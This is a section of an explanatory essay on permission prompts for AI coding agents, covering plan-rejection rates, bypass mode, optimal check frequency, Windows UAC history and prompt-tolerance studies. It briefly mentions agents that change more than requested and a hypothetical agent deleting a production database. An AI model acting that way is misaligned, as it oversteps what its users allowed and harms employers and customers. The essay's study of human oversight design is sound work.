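### Why do users reject plans more often than commands?

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, so they do examine some of what they are asked to approve.

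To reject a request, a user has to look at it and find something wrong with it. The rejection rate is therefore roughly *r* × *q*, where *r* is the share of requests that users examine and *q* is the share of those that contain something they object to. Plans could have a higher *r*, a higher *q*, or both, so their higher rejection rate doesn't show that users examine them 13 times as closely as commands.

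Plans probably have a higher *q*, because each step gives the user something else to object to. Suppose users objected to each step as often as they now refuse a single command, 3% of the time, and independently of the other steps. They would reject a plan with *k* steps with probability

1 − 0.97ᵏ

which reaches 39% at about 16 steps. A plan for a small repair has fewer steps than that, but a plan for a large feature could easily have more. The number of things to object to could therefore explain much of the gap, even if users paid the same attention to every step.

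Plans can also reveal, before work begins, the problems that most often make developers step in. Besides misunderstood tasks, developers told Wu and colleagues about agents that chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). By contrast, a request to run `npm test` shows almost nothing about these problems.

A plan also gives users more information than a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things that products ask people to approve. Someone may read a one-line command carefully and still find no reason to refuse it.

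Researchers could separate these explanations by planting the same flaw, such as deleting a colleague's branch, in a plan for some users and in a single command for others. Without such a test, the gap is only weak evidence that people give less attention to commands than to plans.

### What does choosing bypass mode reveal?

A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026. Economists call inferring what people want from what they choose "revealed preference", but a choice shows only that someone preferred one available option to the others. These users may have wanted some questions and still preferred bypass mode to the other modes available.

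Suppose a programmer is willing to answer 20 prompts a day. Manual mode produces 100 and bypass mode produces none, so the programmer chooses bypass mode. In the usage data, this person looks the same as someone who never wants a prompt. If the product added a mode with five prompts a day, the programmer might well switch to it.

Some people seem to choose bypass mode for this reason, as Zhong and colleagues concluded from their damage reports. Automatic review gives them another choice, but the gap between it and manual mode may still be wide. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex users would get 7.2 prompts per 100 actions in manual mode and 0.03 under automatic review. Anyone who wants one prompt per 100 actions has to set that up with rules.

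Most developers say they want agents to ask them some questions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. More than half of the answers were requests for agents that work within limits, show what they are doing, or can undo it.

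In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants supervised agents through multi-step tasks and repaired the agents' mistakes, checking either occasionally along the way or once at the end. Thirty-nine of them (81%) preferred the occasional checks, which also reduced average completion time by 13.5%. In a smaller, earlier study, one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

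The researchers' model chooses when to check by weighing the time each check takes against the work that a late discovery would waste. A simplified version shows how the best number of checks changes as agents improve. Let *C* be the time a check takes, *e* the chance of a mistake at each step, and *w* the time needed to redo a step. If the user checks every *k* steps and catches every mistake, a mistake wastes about *k*/2 steps on average, so the cost per step is roughly

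*C*/*k* + *e* × *w* × *k*/2

This is lowest when *k* = √(2*C* ÷ (*e* × *w*)). If mistakes become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes only ten times longer. Better agents need fewer checks, but the number of checks should fall more slowly than the number of mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues compared occasional checks only with a check at the end, so their experiment can't show how many checks would be too many. It also tested whether people could keep a task on course. Permission prompts have a different purpose, and most of them concern harmless actions.

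Defaults make people's settings harder to interpret, because someone who keeps one may never have looked at the alternatives. Cursor, for example, has made automatic review the default for new users. Choosing bypass mode is stronger evidence of what a user prefers, because the user has to get past a warning. But a user who saves that choice as the default can add hundreds of bypass sessions to the statistics with a single decision.

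The number of prompts people will tolerate probably varies from person to person, since developers differ widely in how much freedom they give agents. At best, the share of people who choose bypass mode indicates how many find one product's manual mode worse than the risks of bypassing it.

The person who turns prompts off may also bear little of the loss. If an agent deletes a production database, the programmer's employer and its customers suffer most of the damage. Let *s* be the share of the loss that falls on the user. The prompt is worthwhile for the user only if

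*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*

In the earlier example with 90% detection, a prompt took five seconds to answer and saved 26 seconds on average. A user who bears a tenth of the loss saves only 2.6 seconds, which is less than the prompt takes, so it is reasonable for that user to turn the prompt off even though doing so is bad for everyone together.

Administrators may set controls that are too strict, because they may be held responsible for a loss but don't have to respond to the approval prompts themselves. Gomes and McPeak report that some of Cursor's enterprise customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but they don't specify which controls were responsible.

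### User Account Control in Windows

Microsoft faced a similar problem with Windows Vista, whose User Account Control (UAC) asked for approval before a program made a system-level change, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. In the October 2008 post *User Account Control*, Fathi, then the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reported what happened as the prompts became less common.

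| | Early Vista | After updates, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts that home users with administrator accounts approved | 89% | 91% |

The number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell by 78%, as software companies stopped requiring administrator rights their programs didn't need. People also install less software as a computer gets older, which reduces prompts whether or not the software improves.

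Users didn't become more selective about the prompts that remained. Fathi was concerned that they were answering out of habit. The figures can't prove this, because careful users would also approve most prompts if nearly all of them came from legitimate software. But the figures also don't suggest that people refuse more prompts once a product removes the unnecessary ones.

Microsoft had more success in making the prompts understandable. In one lab study, 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a Vista prompt, compared with 83% for new designs for Windows 7. Fathi didn't report whether participants also made better decisions.

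Windows Vista in effect offered only two settings for User Account Control (UAC), "always notify" and "never notify", and some expert users turned UAC off. Windows 7 added two settings between them. According to Computerworld, Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts than in Vista.

### Has anyone measured a threshold?

No study has measured how many permission prompts users of AI agents will accept before they stop reading them or switch them off. The closest figure comes from Microsoft's work on Windows 7. In *Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post, DeVaan reported that people found UAC prompts irritating and disruptive if they saw more than two in a session. A session lasted until shutdown or for one day, whichever was shorter.

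The figure came from a study of two groups using an early version of Windows 7. Half the users had the "always notify" setting, and about 15% of their sessions had more than two prompts. The other half had the new default, which skipped some prompts, and about 4% of their sessions had more than two. Malware infections were about equally common in both groups, but DeVaan gave no sample size, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

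Agents can exceed two prompts quickly. At the average rates above, Kiro's command-line users would get two prompts in about 13 tool calls, and Codex users in manual mode would get two in about 28 actions. The small repair to `auth.ts` takes four prompts in Claude Code's Manual mode. But Microsoft's figure is for irritation, and people may keep reading prompts that irritate them. Someone who has given an agent an hour's work may also accept more prompts than someone who only wants to change a setting.

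Counting prompts also gives a simple question and a long shell command the same weight. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a finer measure for agents that ask clarifying questions. Each question adds one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. In the study, people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they judged one conversation to take more effort, it had the higher score 75% of the time.

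Zhang and colleagues tested limits of one to three questions per customer-service task on agents, with AI models playing the customers. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. The limits reduced the demand on the customers' attention by 36–73%, and the agents' task-completion scores were 86–94% of their scores without a limit.

On average, the limits lowered task performance by 4.7 points and saved 15.8 points of attention, each on a 100-point scale. The limits suit anyone who would give up more than about 0.3 points of performance to save one point of attention. Zhang and colleagues note that users differ in how much they would give up, and that nobody knows the amount in advance. The limits exempted the closest thing in the study to a permission prompt, the confirmations that the customer-service rules required.
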